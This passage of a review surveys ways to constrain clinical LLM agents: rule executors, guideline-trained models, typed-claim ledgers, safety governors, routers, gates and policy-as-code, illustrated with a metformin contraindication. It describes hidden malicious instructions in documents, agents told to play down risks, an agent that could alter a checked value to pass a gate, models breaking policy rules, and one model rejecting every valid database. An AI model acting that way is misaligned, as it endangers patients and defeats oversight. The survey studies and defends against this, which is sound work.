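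Using a structured state instead of free text raised agreement on the final plan by about nine points, and calculating the stage with rules added only about two more. The exact stage has limited effect because many stages lead to the same treatment scenario. Small errors matter more for a numerical contraindication, since misreading an eGFR of 27 as 37 would put the patient on the wrong side of the threshold.

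Lu and colleagues also replaced parts of MedDEx one at a time. When the model, rather than the executor, chose the scenario, plan agreement fell by 4.7 points. When the model received the guidelines for all nine scenarios at the writing stage, agreement fell by 15.7 points. Much of MedDEx's success therefore comes from showing the model only the guidance that applies. Having software choose that guidance also helps, but less. The same approach might work for metformin, because a model given only the rule for an eGFR below 30 would have less text to misapply.

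MedDEx is weak at handling missing facts. The model may record some conditions as unknown, such as the tumour's mutation status, but the version Lu and colleagues evaluated also relied on default values. They did not test stricter input checks or abstention. If a missing eGFR defaulted to normal, MedDEx would again allow metformin.

### Training the guideline into the model

*MedGuideX* instead translates guideline recommendations into Python and uses the code to train a model, not to run on patients. If the training works, the model applies the guideline's logic by itself and needs no fixed list of conditions.

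The functions produce two kinds of training questions. In a factual question, software invents a patient, runs the function and records the guideline's answer. In a counterfactual question, it changes one fact and asks what the answer would have been:

Y_obs = f(X_obs, X_hid, x_int)

Y_cf = f(X_obs, X_hid, x̂_int)

X_obs stands for the facts given to the model, and X_hid for the facts withheld from it. The software changes the fact x_int to x̂_int and keeps the others the same. The model receives the original answer, Y_obs, and must work out the new one, Y_cf.

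For example, a question could give an eGFR of 40 and the answer "weigh whether to continue metformin", but hide whether the patient takes the drug. The model would have to infer that the patient takes it, because otherwise the advice would have been not to start it. If the eGFR then changed to 27, the correct answer would be to stop metformin. The developers keep only questions where the change alters the answer, so the model gets many examples of thresholds that matter.

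Training begins with worked explanations of both kinds of question. The model then practises on factual questions, and software rewards it when its answer matches the function's. *MedGuideX* reports that this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B on four medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training on the guidelines' text instead lowered it to 48.5%, so converting the guidelines into functions seems to have helped. CPGPrompt, which has a model answer the questions in a guideline tree, scored 40.2%, but it wasn't designed for general diagnosis. GPT-5.0, a much larger model, scored 65.3%.

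Two physicians also compared explanations by the trained model and GPT-5.0 for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Excluding ties, the physicians preferred the trained model's explanations in 77% of judgements. They rated its explanations about as clear as GPT-5.0's but much more complete.

These results show that a model can learn something general from executable guidelines, including for cases that don't fit a prepared list of conditions. They are weaker evidence that it will obey a particular rule, because the benchmarks test diagnosis and medical knowledge, and none of them measures rule violations. Across the four benchmarks, training the 9B model corrected 325 wrong answers but made 93 right answers wrong. That is a worthwhile improvement for a diagnostic assistant, but it would be unacceptable for a list of contraindications because nobody could tell in advance which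 rules had stopped working.

Rules are also easier to change in a graph. When metformin's label gets a new warning, someone can edit the relevant node and test it, whereas a trained model may need more training and would then need testing on everything else. Lu and colleagues didn't include MedGuideX in their comparison, so the two approaches haven't been compared directly. They could work together, with a model trained on guidelines reading the record and an executor applying the hard rules.

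### Would a stronger model close the gap?

The comparison in MedDEx is uneven in one respect, because GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rule packs but the models compared with those rules were far weaker. The fairest test would have a model as strong as those two choose the scenarios from the same patient states, but Lu and colleagues didn't run it.

Stronger models should at least supply better facts. Ahn cites a study of clinical calculations in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT. Calculators don't make arithmetic mistakes, so most of the remaining errors, which were far less common among the GPT agents, presumably came from choosing the wrong calculator or entering the wrong values.

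The LungCURE results suggest the same thing. Hao and colleagues tested larger models on a sample of the cases, and Qwen3.5-397B got the exact stage right for 61% of patients in Chinese and 59% in English without staging software. That is almost twice MedDEx's best result with a small model, although the samples and inputs differed. Size alone didn't ensure accuracy, since GPT-5.2 managed about 36% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 25% and 28%.

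Rules still seemed to help these larger models. LCAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate of exact staging from 36% to 48% in Chinese and from 35% to 50% in English. But LCAgent also splits up the task and gives the model selected guideline text, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone. One of Hao and colleagues' two measures of treatment quality fell in 10 of 12 English comparisons, although they describe the improvement as consistent across almost all models and tasks. With Qwen3.5-397B, that measure dropped from 39.4 to 12.9.

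Evidence on whether stronger models follow a guideline better is mixed. Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave 16 models the full guideline for each MEGA-CDP case. Qwen3-8B reached the right outcome in 60.9% of cases and the much stronger GPT-5.4 in only 63.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 75.4% and Qwen3-235B in 75.8%. These figures aren't comparable with MedDEx's 96.3%, because Lu and colleagues scored the conclusions differently. In their test, a single call to Qwen3-8B got 83.2%.

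The study also measured how far each model's steps strayed from the guideline's path:

PCC = (1/K) Σ (1 − C)

PCC is the pathway consistency cost, and lower is better. Software lines up the model's steps with the reference steps in order, which produces K pairs, and C is a judge model's score for how well each pair matches. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length had a PCC of 50.2%, against 34.3% for the ordinary version. Some of that difference may be harmless, because the measure penalises redundant steps as well as wrong ones. Both versions reached the right outcome in 63.0% of cases, so the extra reasoning did not improve accuracy.

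All the models did much worse when they had to ask questions to get the facts. Outcome accuracy fell by 40.5 points on average, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 45.4%. A graph could help even if the model made the decisions, because the current node identifies the next fact to ask for.

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test of newer models outside medicine. It gave 11 models 240 tasks in areas such as tax, procurement and computer security, with the facts scattered across many files. When the models received a rule graph that experts had checked, the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 60.4%, while GPT-5.5, from earlier in the year, scored 52.6%. The score combines the correctness of the answer with the quality of the reasoning, so the share of correct answers was probably higher. Models are improving, but even with a correct graph they didn't always apply the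 rules correctly.

Models scored much lower on larger graphs. When they had to find the rules themselves, their average score fell from 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 on tasks with at least 14. Even with the rules supplied, results varied widely by field. GPT-6.1-Sol, for example, scored 86.4% on tax but 25.2% on database administration. The metformin graph has only three nodes, and a strong model would rarely fail to compare 27 with 30. A lung cancer guideline with many interacting conditions is a more serious test.

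More reasoning may not make models better at applying rules. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of 6,232 tasks on taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law, found that additional reasoning effort didn't consistently help frontier models. Training improved their performance, but reliable gains on complete tasks remained limited, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on training alone.

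Access to software doesn't solve the problem either if the model has to write the checks itself. In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct*, Klein and Hoffart (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a company's rules and the code that enforced them, and asked whether sales databases obeyed the rules. The model rejected all 50 valid databases, even with high reasoning effort and a tool for running its own queries. A classifier that used seven checks compiled from the same rules made no errors.

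The result is weaker evidence against reasoning models than it looks, because GPT-5.5 had apparently misread just one rule. At high effort, it identified all 50 invalid databases but also rejected all 50 valid ones for the same supposed violation. The pilot also covered only two models. Still, a clinical agent with this problem would block every safe prescription, and prompting it to be more careful probably wouldn't help. Someone would have to write the check once and test it on known cases, as Lu and colleagues did for their rule packs.

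Better models will probably narrow the 20-point gap, and for short rules they may already have closed it. Hospitals would still have reason to run contraindication rules as software, because a few tests around the threshold can show how the software will treat every eGFR it receives, while no practical number of test prompts can show this for a model. The tiny margin on MedGUIDE suggests that the case for an executor is weaker where the guideline leaves several options open.

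## How are the roles, messages and reasoning of agents restricted?

A rule executor can remove metformin from the options, but in a system like MedDEx a language model still reads the record beforehand and writes the plan afterwards. Designers therefore also limit what each agent may read, the form and recipients of its messages, and the steps its reasoning must follow. How well a restriction holds depends mainly on whether software enforces it or the agent's prompt merely states it.

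### Stating a role and enforcing it

A designer can write most restrictions either way. A team of agents treating the diabetes patient might have these:

| Restriction | Stated in a prompt | Enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| View | "Take the eGFR only from laboratory results" | The agent receives the laboratory results and no letters |
| Message format | "Mention any contraindication" | Software rejects a message with an empty contraindication field |
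| Route | "Consult the kidney agent before finishing" | Software sends every draft plan to the kidney agent |
| Tools | "Do not order drugs" | The agent has no ordering tool |

An agent can ignore any of the prompts. It can't quote a letter it never received or use a tool it doesn't have.

Some systems restrict agents only through prompts. *From Passive to Proactive* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes eight agents that interview patients before they see a doctor. The prompts tell the record-keeping and questioning agents not to invent or infer medical facts, not to ask leading questions, and to admit uncertainty. They also include examples of good and bad behaviour. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the architecture enforces these limits. For example, no software would stop an agent from recording "no allergies" for a patient who never answered the question about allergies.

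The same system divides the interview into 13 subtasks, such as the allergy history, and keeps each one open until it scores at least 0.85 for validity and completeness. Software can apply this threshold without error, but a model assigns the score, so a subtask can close after a vague answer if the model scores it too highly.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents in general, not only medical ones. Each agent has a charter that specifies its purpose, its capabilities, the message formats it may use and the content it must not send or receive. A separate configuration lists which agents may contact each other. Ordinary code checks the routes, declared formats and capabilities, while a language model checks anything that requires reading, such as whether a message strays outside the agent's role. If the checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies.

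On six benchmarks, deliberate attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in a document succeeded 71.5% to 86.3% less often than against unguarded agents, depending on the model that ran the agents. Accidental errors are harder to catch this way, because an agent that misreads the eGFR as 52 can still send a correctly formatted message along a permitted route.

### TumorBoard's claims and ledger

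A message format is more useful if it also requires agents to give the source of each fact. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea for brain tumours, where treatment depends on a series of scans, pathology, genetic markers and earlier treatment.

A "timeline curator" first turns the record into a list of events. It stores the date of each event separately from the date someone documented it, and links each corrected finding to the one it replaces. Other agents may add conclusions, but they can't change the source evidence. In the diabetes patient's case, the eGFR of 52 would keep the date of the original blood test even if the hospital scanned the letter yesterday. If the letter gave no clear date, the curator would store a range of possible dates and flag the uncertainty.

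Five specialist agents cover radiology, pathology, molecular tests, guidelines and treatment planning, and each sees only the parts of the case needed for its task. The radiology agent can't recommend treatment, the planner can't reinterpret pathology slides and the guideline agent can't invent facts about the patient. These limits are at least partly instructions in the agents' prompts. Restricting what each agent sees makes some of the limits firmer, because a planner can't reinterpret slides it never receives. Since every message is labelled with its type, software could also reject a treatment recommendation from the radiology agent, but Liu and colleagues don't describe such a check.

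The specialists exchange typed claims instead of free-form reasoning. Each claim has an identifier and a type, and separate fields for:

- the text of the claim
- the evidence for it
- the period in which it holds
- the agent's confidence
- its prerequisites
- the claims it conflicts with
- the action it proposes

An agent may leave the evidence field empty only if it is asking a question or deferring. For example, a kidney agent could claim that metformin is contraindicated, cite the latest eGFR and the drug label as evidence, and propose excluding metformin. If a coordinator later wrote "monitor renal function", the original claim would still be on file.

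All claims go into a ledger, which is a directed graph. Its edges record which evidence supports a claim, which claims conflict, which newer finding replaces an older one, and which findings a recommendation depends on. The ledger rejects circular support, so two agents can't cite each other as evidence. Conflicting claims both stay active until one is replaced, qualified or deferred. A recommendation also takes the lowest confidence of the claims it requires:

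c(recommendation) = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

A recommendation can't have a higher confidence than a claim it depends on. For example, if a recommendation to start metformin depends on an eGFR claim with a confidence of 0.4, its own confidence can't exceed 0.4. This rule doesn't protect against an agent misreading a value with high confidence, because the agents estimate their own confidence.

An "adversarial critic" then looks for faults. It sees the case and the claims but not the other agents' private reasoning. This restriction is sensible because seeing such reasoning made Ghafouri's judges worse at spotting misreported values. The critic works through a fixed list of challenges that includes missing prerequisites, outdated sources, guidelines written for other kinds of patient, overlooked contraindications and false consensus. The challenged agent must produce new evidence, narrow its claim,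 lower its confidence or accept deferral. It can't repeat its argument at greater length. The debate ends when no high-risk contradiction remains or the rounds run out.

The last check is the safety governor, which has stricter requirements for riskier recommendations. A descriptive summary needs supporting evidence. For a diagnosis, the agents must also have resolved any contradictions. A treatment also needs a current guideline, complete prerequisites and a monitoring plan. The governor marks each recommendation as supported, qualified, deferred or blocked. A chair agent writes the final note but cannot override a blocked state.

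The chair therefore can't soften a contraindication, as the rewriting model in MedAgents can, but this protection depends on how well the governor decides what to block. Code can check that a required field is present or that a guideline has the right version number. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes some judgement, and Liu and colleagues don't specify whether code or a model does this.

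### Results with and without the governor

Liu and colleagues tested TumorBoard on 360 cases of initial diagnosis, planning after surgery, surveillance and recurrence, including a separate safety set. One clinical author assembled each case, and another independently listed the acceptable actions, their prerequisites and any contraindications. The action F1 measures how well a system's recommendations match this list. A recommendation counted as harmful if it could plausibly injure the patient.

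| System | Action F1 | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.612 | 14.2% |
| Single agent with retrieval | 0.659 | 11.3% |
| Single agent that plans and criticises its plan | 0.694 | 9.1% |
| Council of specialists in free chat | 0.708 | 8.7% |
| Council with typed claims | 0.741 | 6.8% |
| TumorBoard | 0.772 | 3.9% |

Giving the agents separate roles did little by itself to reduce harmful recommendations. The free-chat council, which had specialists and a critic, made them almost as often as a single agent that criticised its own plan. Adding typed claims lowered the rate further, and adding the governor lowered it again.

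Some of the improvement over the simplest systems may come from extra computation. Liu and colleagues say that all the systems had the same token budget, but the costs they report range from 0.18 for the single prompt to 0.84 for TumorBoard. The typed council cost 0.78, so extra computation matters less when comparing the last two rows.

They also removed parts of TumorBoard one at a time. "Unsupported consensus" means that the agents agreed on something without evidence for it:

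| Version | Action F1 | Unsupported consensus | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TumorBoard | 0.772 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Without the ledger | 0.733 | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Without the critic | 0.749 | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Without the governor | 0.776 | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Unrestricted chat | 0.708 | 13.2% | 12.8% |

In this comparison, the governor lowered the rate of harmful recommendations by 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 10.5), but it raised the rate of false deferrals, where the system held back a recommendation it should have made, by 4.3 points (2.1 to 6.5).

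However, the two tables are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues say the typed council lacks only the safety governor, so it should be the same system as TumorBoard without the governor. Yet the rate of harmful recommendations was 6.8% for the typed council and 11.7% for TumorBoard without the governor. The governor's effect on accuracy also differs, as adding it raises the action F1 by 0.031 in the first table and lowers it by 0.004 in the second.

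The typed council may differ from TumorBoard in some other way that the paper doesn't describe, but that wouldn't explain the free-chat results. Free chat has an action F1 of 0.708 in both tables, which suggests that they report the same runs, but its harm rate is 8.7% in one and 12.8% in the other. A stricter definition of harm might account for the higher rates in the second table, but then the rate for full TumorBoard should probably have risen too, and it is 3.9% in both. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed on what was harmful or name the language model they used, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test.

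If the first table is right, the governor reduced harm by only 2.9 points, and the 4.3-point increase in false deferrals looks like a much bigger drawback. The results in both tables still support having a governor, but its benefit could be less than half the headline figure.

TumorBoard became less safe when Liu and colleagues tampered with the cases. Harmful recommendations rose from 3.9% to:

- 4.9% with a malicious instruction hidden in a document
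- 5.8% with a decisive finding deleted
- 6.1% with a confident false claim from one specialist
- 6.7% with a plausible but incompatible note added
- 7.2% with an older version of a guideline clause

The old guideline did the most damage, perhaps because a recommendation that cites an outdated clause can still look fully supported.

The paper reports that TumorBoard deferred 84.2% of unsafe cases when a decisive finding was missing, but this figure may be an F1 score rather than a share of cases. The same column lists 0.786 for intact cases, which matches the F1 score for deferral in the main results.

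### A fixed path for reasoning about strokes

TumorBoard controls what agents send each other, but not how each agent reasons before it writes a claim. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai Sixth People's Hospital restricted the reasoning too. Their paper, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, covers ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. Doctors must decide quickly whether to dissolve the clot with a drug (thrombolysis) or remove it through a catheter (thrombectomy). The drug has strict contraindications because it can cause fatal bleeding.

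One agent summarises the case. The prompt then guides the model through four diagnostic steps, which neurologists, interventional radiologists and emergency physicians condensed from guidelines. Finally, the model must choose one of four answers: thrombolysis, thrombectomy, standard medical therapy, or a condition other than ischaemic stroke.

Yan and colleagues compared this framework with the same models answering freely, using records from two hospitals and published case reports:

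| Model | Correct treatment, model alone | Correct treatment, with framework |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4% | 54.1% |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 57.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.9% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.4% | 82.5% |

Every model improved. For comparison, about half the patients received standard medical therapy, so a program that always chose it would have beaten GPT-OSS-20B working alone. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because the models working alone wrote free text that an automated grader had to interpret, and an answer chosen from a list is harder to misread.

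Yan and colleagues then measured how much each component contributed. The four-step path raised treatment accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over a direct question. A longer path, which included more of the guidelines, raised it by 5.2 points. They give no margin of error for the 1.1-point difference, so it doesn't establish that shorter paths are better, but the extra detail didn't help. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning added nothing once a model had the guideline's rules. The steps in the stroke study contained guideline content, which may have been the useful part.

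Restricting the answers to a list raised treatment accuracy by 3.8 points but lowered accuracy in classifying the cause of the stroke by 5.1 points. Designers therefore need to test the restriction on each task.

The list of treatments has two problems that matter for contraindications. It has no option for "not enough information", and the study excluded incomplete cases, so its accuracy figures don't measure how the models would handle them. The list also puts thrombectomy alone in the same category as thrombectomy combined with thrombolysis. Some patients can safely have thrombectomy but not thrombolysis, and the answer "thrombectomy" doesn't tell the doctor whether the model would give them both.

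The stroke rules are still in prompts, and thrombolysis is always one of the permitted answers, so a model can choose it despite a contraindication. The framework reduced the average share of cases containing invented information from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an important omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. These reductions are worthwhile, but the remaining rates are much too high for a system with no separate check. Yan and colleagues recommend that future studies test a review of contraindications and deferral when information is missing.

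In a further test, 12 physicians made treatment decisions for 161 new patients, whose cases were randomly assigned to review with or without the framework's output. Their decisions were correct 73.1% of the time without the output and 88.6% with it. Junior doctors from other specialties improved the most, from 60.0% to 84.6%.

The improvement is probably real, but the reported confidence interval is too narrow. The odds of a correct decision were 2.86 times as high with the output (reported 95% confidence interval 2.27 to 3.60). According to the methods, one physician judged each case once, for a total of 161 decisions. A rough calculation with that number gives an interval of about 1.2 to 6.7. The reported interval would fit nearly 2,000 decisions, about the number expected if all 12 physicians had judged every case.

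### Fixed routes between agents

When software decides which agent runs next, a model can't skip a step the way it can when the step exists only in its prompt. Healink, a system that answers patients' questions after they have gone home, uses such routing (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*).

Each message first reaches a safety router. If the message describes an emergency, such as chest pain, severe bleeding or suicidal thoughts, the router alerts a clinician and no language model writes a reply. The emergency triggers are hard-coded, so a model can't classify a case of chest pain as probably harmless. The router ends the session for malicious or meaningless messages and sends administrative requests elsewhere. Routine questions follow a fixed graph with at most five transitions per turn, and the software logs each transition.

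Guan and colleagues argue that safety instructions in prompts are fragile because they depend on the model's interpretation, other instructions can override them, and the model can break them without leaving a trace. That is a good argument for a router, but their experiments don't show how well this one works. They tested the system on 400 real follow-up questions, all from patients with an established diagnosis and a current prescription. They measured the effect of removing the memory and retrieval agents but not the router, and they don't report how many emergencies the router caught or missed. Fixed triggers may miss patients who don't use the expected words, such as someone who writes that an elephant is sitting on their chest.

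Healink also uses a software filter that compares every drug in the model's finished reply with the patient's prescriptions and blocks the reply if it mentions any other drug. Guan and colleagues call this a deterministic safety guarantee, but it covers only whether the patient has a prescription for each drug. Suppose a patient takes metformin and their eGFR has just fallen to 27. Metformin is still on the prescription list, so a reply that encourages them to keep taking it would pass the filter.

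The filter can also block good advice. Someone with failing kidneys should know to avoid ibuprofen, which is sold without a prescription and can damage the kidneys further. But the system isn't allowed to discuss drugs outside the prescription list, even to warn against them. An earlier check ends the conversation if the patient asks about a drug that isn't in their record, so a patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe might be told only why the system can't answer.

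Removing the prescription check lowered the agreement between Healink's replies and those of the patients' doctors by 0.61 points on a ten-point scale, more than removing any other component. This is evidence that the prescription data made the replies more complete, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous replies the check stopped.

### A gate before diagnosis

Software can also keep an agent from starting until the previous one has finished. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to interview the patient and another to make the diagnosis. The diagnosis agent cannot start until the interview has covered the eight items in the clinical mnemonic OLDCARTS: onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or relieving factors, radiation (whether the pain spreads), timing and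 severity.

The software keeps a value Vᵢ for each item, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the interviewer has covered it. The gate opens only if

σ = V₁ + V₂ + … + V₈ = 8

If the interviewer tries to hand over too early, the software refuses and lists the missing items.

The rule is strict but accepts weak evidence that an item has been covered. The interviewer labels each question with the item it concerns, and the software changes that item's value to 1 as soon as it finds the label, before the patient has answered. A patient who replies "I don't know" to all eight questions therefore gets a complete score. In the tests, diagnosis also began after 15 turns whether or not the interview was complete. Interviews covered an average of 6.7 of the eight items with the gate, up from 2.4 without it.

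The gate made interviews more complete but didn't improve diagnoses. On 150 simulated patients, accuracy was 38.0% without the gate and 32.7% with it, a difference of eight patients that could be due to chance. The full system reached 49.3%, the figure Srivastava and colleagues emphasise, but it took five diagnostic samples instead of one and was scored as correct if any contained the right answer. The extra guesses could explain the whole improvement.

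The five samples also feed a second gate, which is supposed to detect disagreement. A language classifier groups different names for the same condition, and the software calculates the normalised entropy of the groups:

H = −(1 / log₂|C|) Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

|C| is the number of groups, and pⱼ is the share of all listed diagnoses in group j. The system flags a case for closer review if H is above 0.5.

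The formula measures how evenly the diagnoses are spread, not how much the samples disagree. If all five samples list the same three diagnoses, each group has a share of one third and H equals 1, its maximum, despite perfect agreement. H averaged 0.93 in the test, so at least 85% of the cases must have been above the threshold. A reviewer who is warned about nearly every case will soon stop paying attention to the warnings. The tests left out the agent that was meant to act on them.

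The diabetes patient would need a gate with different fields, because OLDCARTS covers symptoms but not current drugs or kidney function. The gate should also check the answer instead of the question. For metformin, it could stay closed until the patient state contained an eGFR with a date, a unit and a link to the laboratory report.

### When models decide whether to escalate

In Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the models themselves decide how closely to examine a case. The system imitates a hospital hierarchy, with agents in up to three tiers playing roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. A recruiter agent picks the specialties and a router agent assigns them to tiers. Each agent then returns four things:

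s = (r, c, δ, η)

Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its written reasoning, and whether it wants to escalate the case. The case becomes a candidate for the next tier if any agent asks to escalate it or the tier as a whole votes to. The agents in the higher tier may refuse the case and send it back. Another model reads all the opinions and makes the final decision.

A model sets each flag, so the system escalates a danger only if an agent notices it, even though the sequence resembles fixed routing and software can follow the flags exactly. As with the moderator's first rating in MDAgents, one early mistake about the eGFR can keep the case from reaching the kidney specialist. Even if an agent raises the flag, the specialist can refuse the case.

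In the experiments, removing the first tier's agents lowered the safety score more than removing either of the other tiers. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones in the tiers above worked almost as well as using the strongest models everywhere, while the reverse order did worse. Kim and colleagues also added agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as the number of these agents grew, though less than it did in MedAgents and MDAgents.

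With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a test of ethical choices in medical triage, compared with 57.1% for the next best methods. It responded appropriately to 64.6% of a set of adversarial medical prompts, compared with 60.6% for a debate between models. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised its triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The models are now old, and the benchmarks test general safety and ethics, not whether the system obeys a particular contraindication.

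Letting models escalate has an advantage over fixed triggers because an agent may recognise a danger that no designer listed, such as chest pain that a patient describes as an elephant on their chest. The system often asked for human review when an agent was more than 90% confident but rated the risk as high or critical. A hospital could use both methods. Fixed triggers would cover known emergencies and contraindications, and any agent could raise a further alarm but could not cancel one that software had raised.

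## How are rules enforced when an agent writes to a record or places an order?

TumorBoard's governor can block a recommendation before a clinician reads it. But an agent with access to the ordering system can send a prescription before anyone reads its advice. A hard rule therefore also needs a check on the order itself, before it executes.

### From a proposed order to an executed one

Suppose an agent proposes metformin for the diabetes patient, whose current eGFR is 27. The check would work like this:

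1. The agent emits a structured request with the patient's identifier, the drug and the dose. The software holds the request instead of executing it.
2. The software fetches the facts that the rules need from a source the agent can't edit. Here it reads the latest eGFR from the laboratory system and ignores any value that the agent supplied.
3. It evaluates the rules. Since 27 is below 30, the contraindication is active.
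4. It refuses the order and tells the agent why. If no rule had forbidden the order, the software would have executed it.
5. The agent may propose something else, such as a different drug, and the new order goes through the same check.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls such a check a gate and defines it as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

Like a rule executor, the function contains no language model, and it doesn't change the database. The agent's reasoning isn't an input, so it can't affect the result.

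Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails to run. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open. If a gate's code crashes, the software logs the error and allows the action, so that a bug doesn't block good actions. This would be dangerous for a contraindication, because a missing eGFR could crash the check and let the metformin order through.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, take the opposite approach. Their system fails closed, and it allows an action only if

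(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ … ∧ no errors

An agent's action goes through only if at least one permit covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every part of the check evaluates without an error. For metformin, a permit could let the agent order diabetes drugs, a requirement could demand a dated eGFR, and a prohibition could exclude the drug when eGFR is below 30. The order would fail if there were no eGFR on record.

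Giving a reason for a refusal seems to help a little. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a rule check, 68.9% when the check refused actions without giving a reason, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and added a hint. The 70.9% rate did not differ significantly from either of the others, but agents given reasons repeated blocked actions less often.

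An agent can also use the reason for a rejection to work out what to change. If the check read the eGFR from the order instead of the laboratory system, an agent told that 27 was too low could change it to 52 and resubmit the order.

The same team wrote a program that edits a refused request until the rules allow it. It found an acceptable edit for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. This would be risky in medicine, because lowering a dose to the highest permitted value is a clinical decision, and the permitted dose may still be wrong for the patient.

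### Which rules code can enforce

MedAgentBench, the simulated health record that Ghafouri used, comes with no safety policy, so in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had language models write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 rules from a description of the record assistant and its tools, and an automated hazard analysis added 38 more.

Of the 88 rules, 31 were background information, made demands on the wider system or were impossible with the available tools. The team judged that code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57. Nearly half of those 34 need only a simple test of the request, such as whether it names a patient. Five need more complex methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information.

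The other 23 depend on interpretation. For example, the assistant should stay neutral and avoid medical judgement under the policy, but there is no simple test for whether a sentence does that. Rules against inventing facts have the same problem. A designer can make some of these rules enforceable by replacing them with narrower ones, but the narrower rules may miss cases that the originals covered.

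Hong and colleagues implemented 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten required medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Those ten are probably the closest to contraindications. The experiment therefore mainly covers rules about identifying patients, confirming entries and filling in fields correctly.

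GPT-5 then attempted 300 ordinary tasks with three sets of tools. It also attempted 50 adversarial tasks, in which a simulated user tried to make it break a rule. The prompt always included the full policy.

| Tools | Violations, ordinary tasks | Violations, adversarial tasks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic web requests | 39.0% | 78.0% | 64% |
| Eight specific tools | 23.0% | 62.0% | 59% |
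| The same eight tools, with rules in code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67% |

The violation counts are zero by design, because the team counted only violations of rules that the code enforces. The experiment tested whether enforcement would stop the agent from completing its tasks, and it didn't. With the same tools, completion rose from 59% to 67% (p < 0.01). The three-point gain over generic web requests could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, since an agent that learns why an action failed can try a safer one.

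Without enforcement, current models probably violate rules less often than the study's figures suggest. On its airline tasks, the violation rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, which is now old too. But even a much lower rate would be a poor reason to leave a patient-identity check in a prompt when a few lines of code can enforce it.

### The same policy in Cedar

Writing 23 rules by hand is manageable, but a hospital could need thousands. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had language models translate the same 88-rule policy into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for authorisation rules.

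Software first derives a list of valid actions and fields from the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules. Cedar's checking software looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model checks whether each rule matches the original text. Gemini 3 Pro then revises the rules using the feedback. To make the comparison with Hong and colleagues fairer, Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from that team's code.

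They tested the Cedar policy on recorded MedAgentBench runs. On ordinary tasks with Hong and colleagues' rules already in force, it would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to write to the record. Across all conditions, it would have blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to write.

Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy than the handwritten code does. It probably does, but the policy also looks much too strict, because it blocks nearly every write even though none of the 300 ordinary tasks was designed to provoke a violation. The evaluation measured coverage but not task completion, and it didn't establish how many of the blocked writes were wrong. A recorded agent can't respond to a refusal, but a live one might have corrected some of the writes. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that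 get in the way.

Some of the rules are also weaker than their names suggest. One forbids a prescription until the user has confirmed an allergy review. Separate software checks for this by looking for words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none" in the user's earlier messages. The rule doesn't compare the drug with the patient's list of allergies, so once the user has typed that allergies are reviewed, the agent could prescribe penicillin to someone allergic to it. Another rule allows access to patient data only for patient care, but it checks only whether the agent has written "patient care" in the purpose field, so an agent that always writes those words will always pass. Hong and colleagues' code uses the same check.

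### Rules about order and timing

Cedar keeps no history and bases each decision on the current request and the facts sent with it, so other software has to track what happened earlier. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which keeps a history of every action with its inputs and results. Agent-C's rules can refer to that history.

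A clinical rule in its language might be:

Before(prescribe(patient = p, drug = d), True, check_allergies(patient = q), p = q)

Agent-C would translate this into a logical formula:

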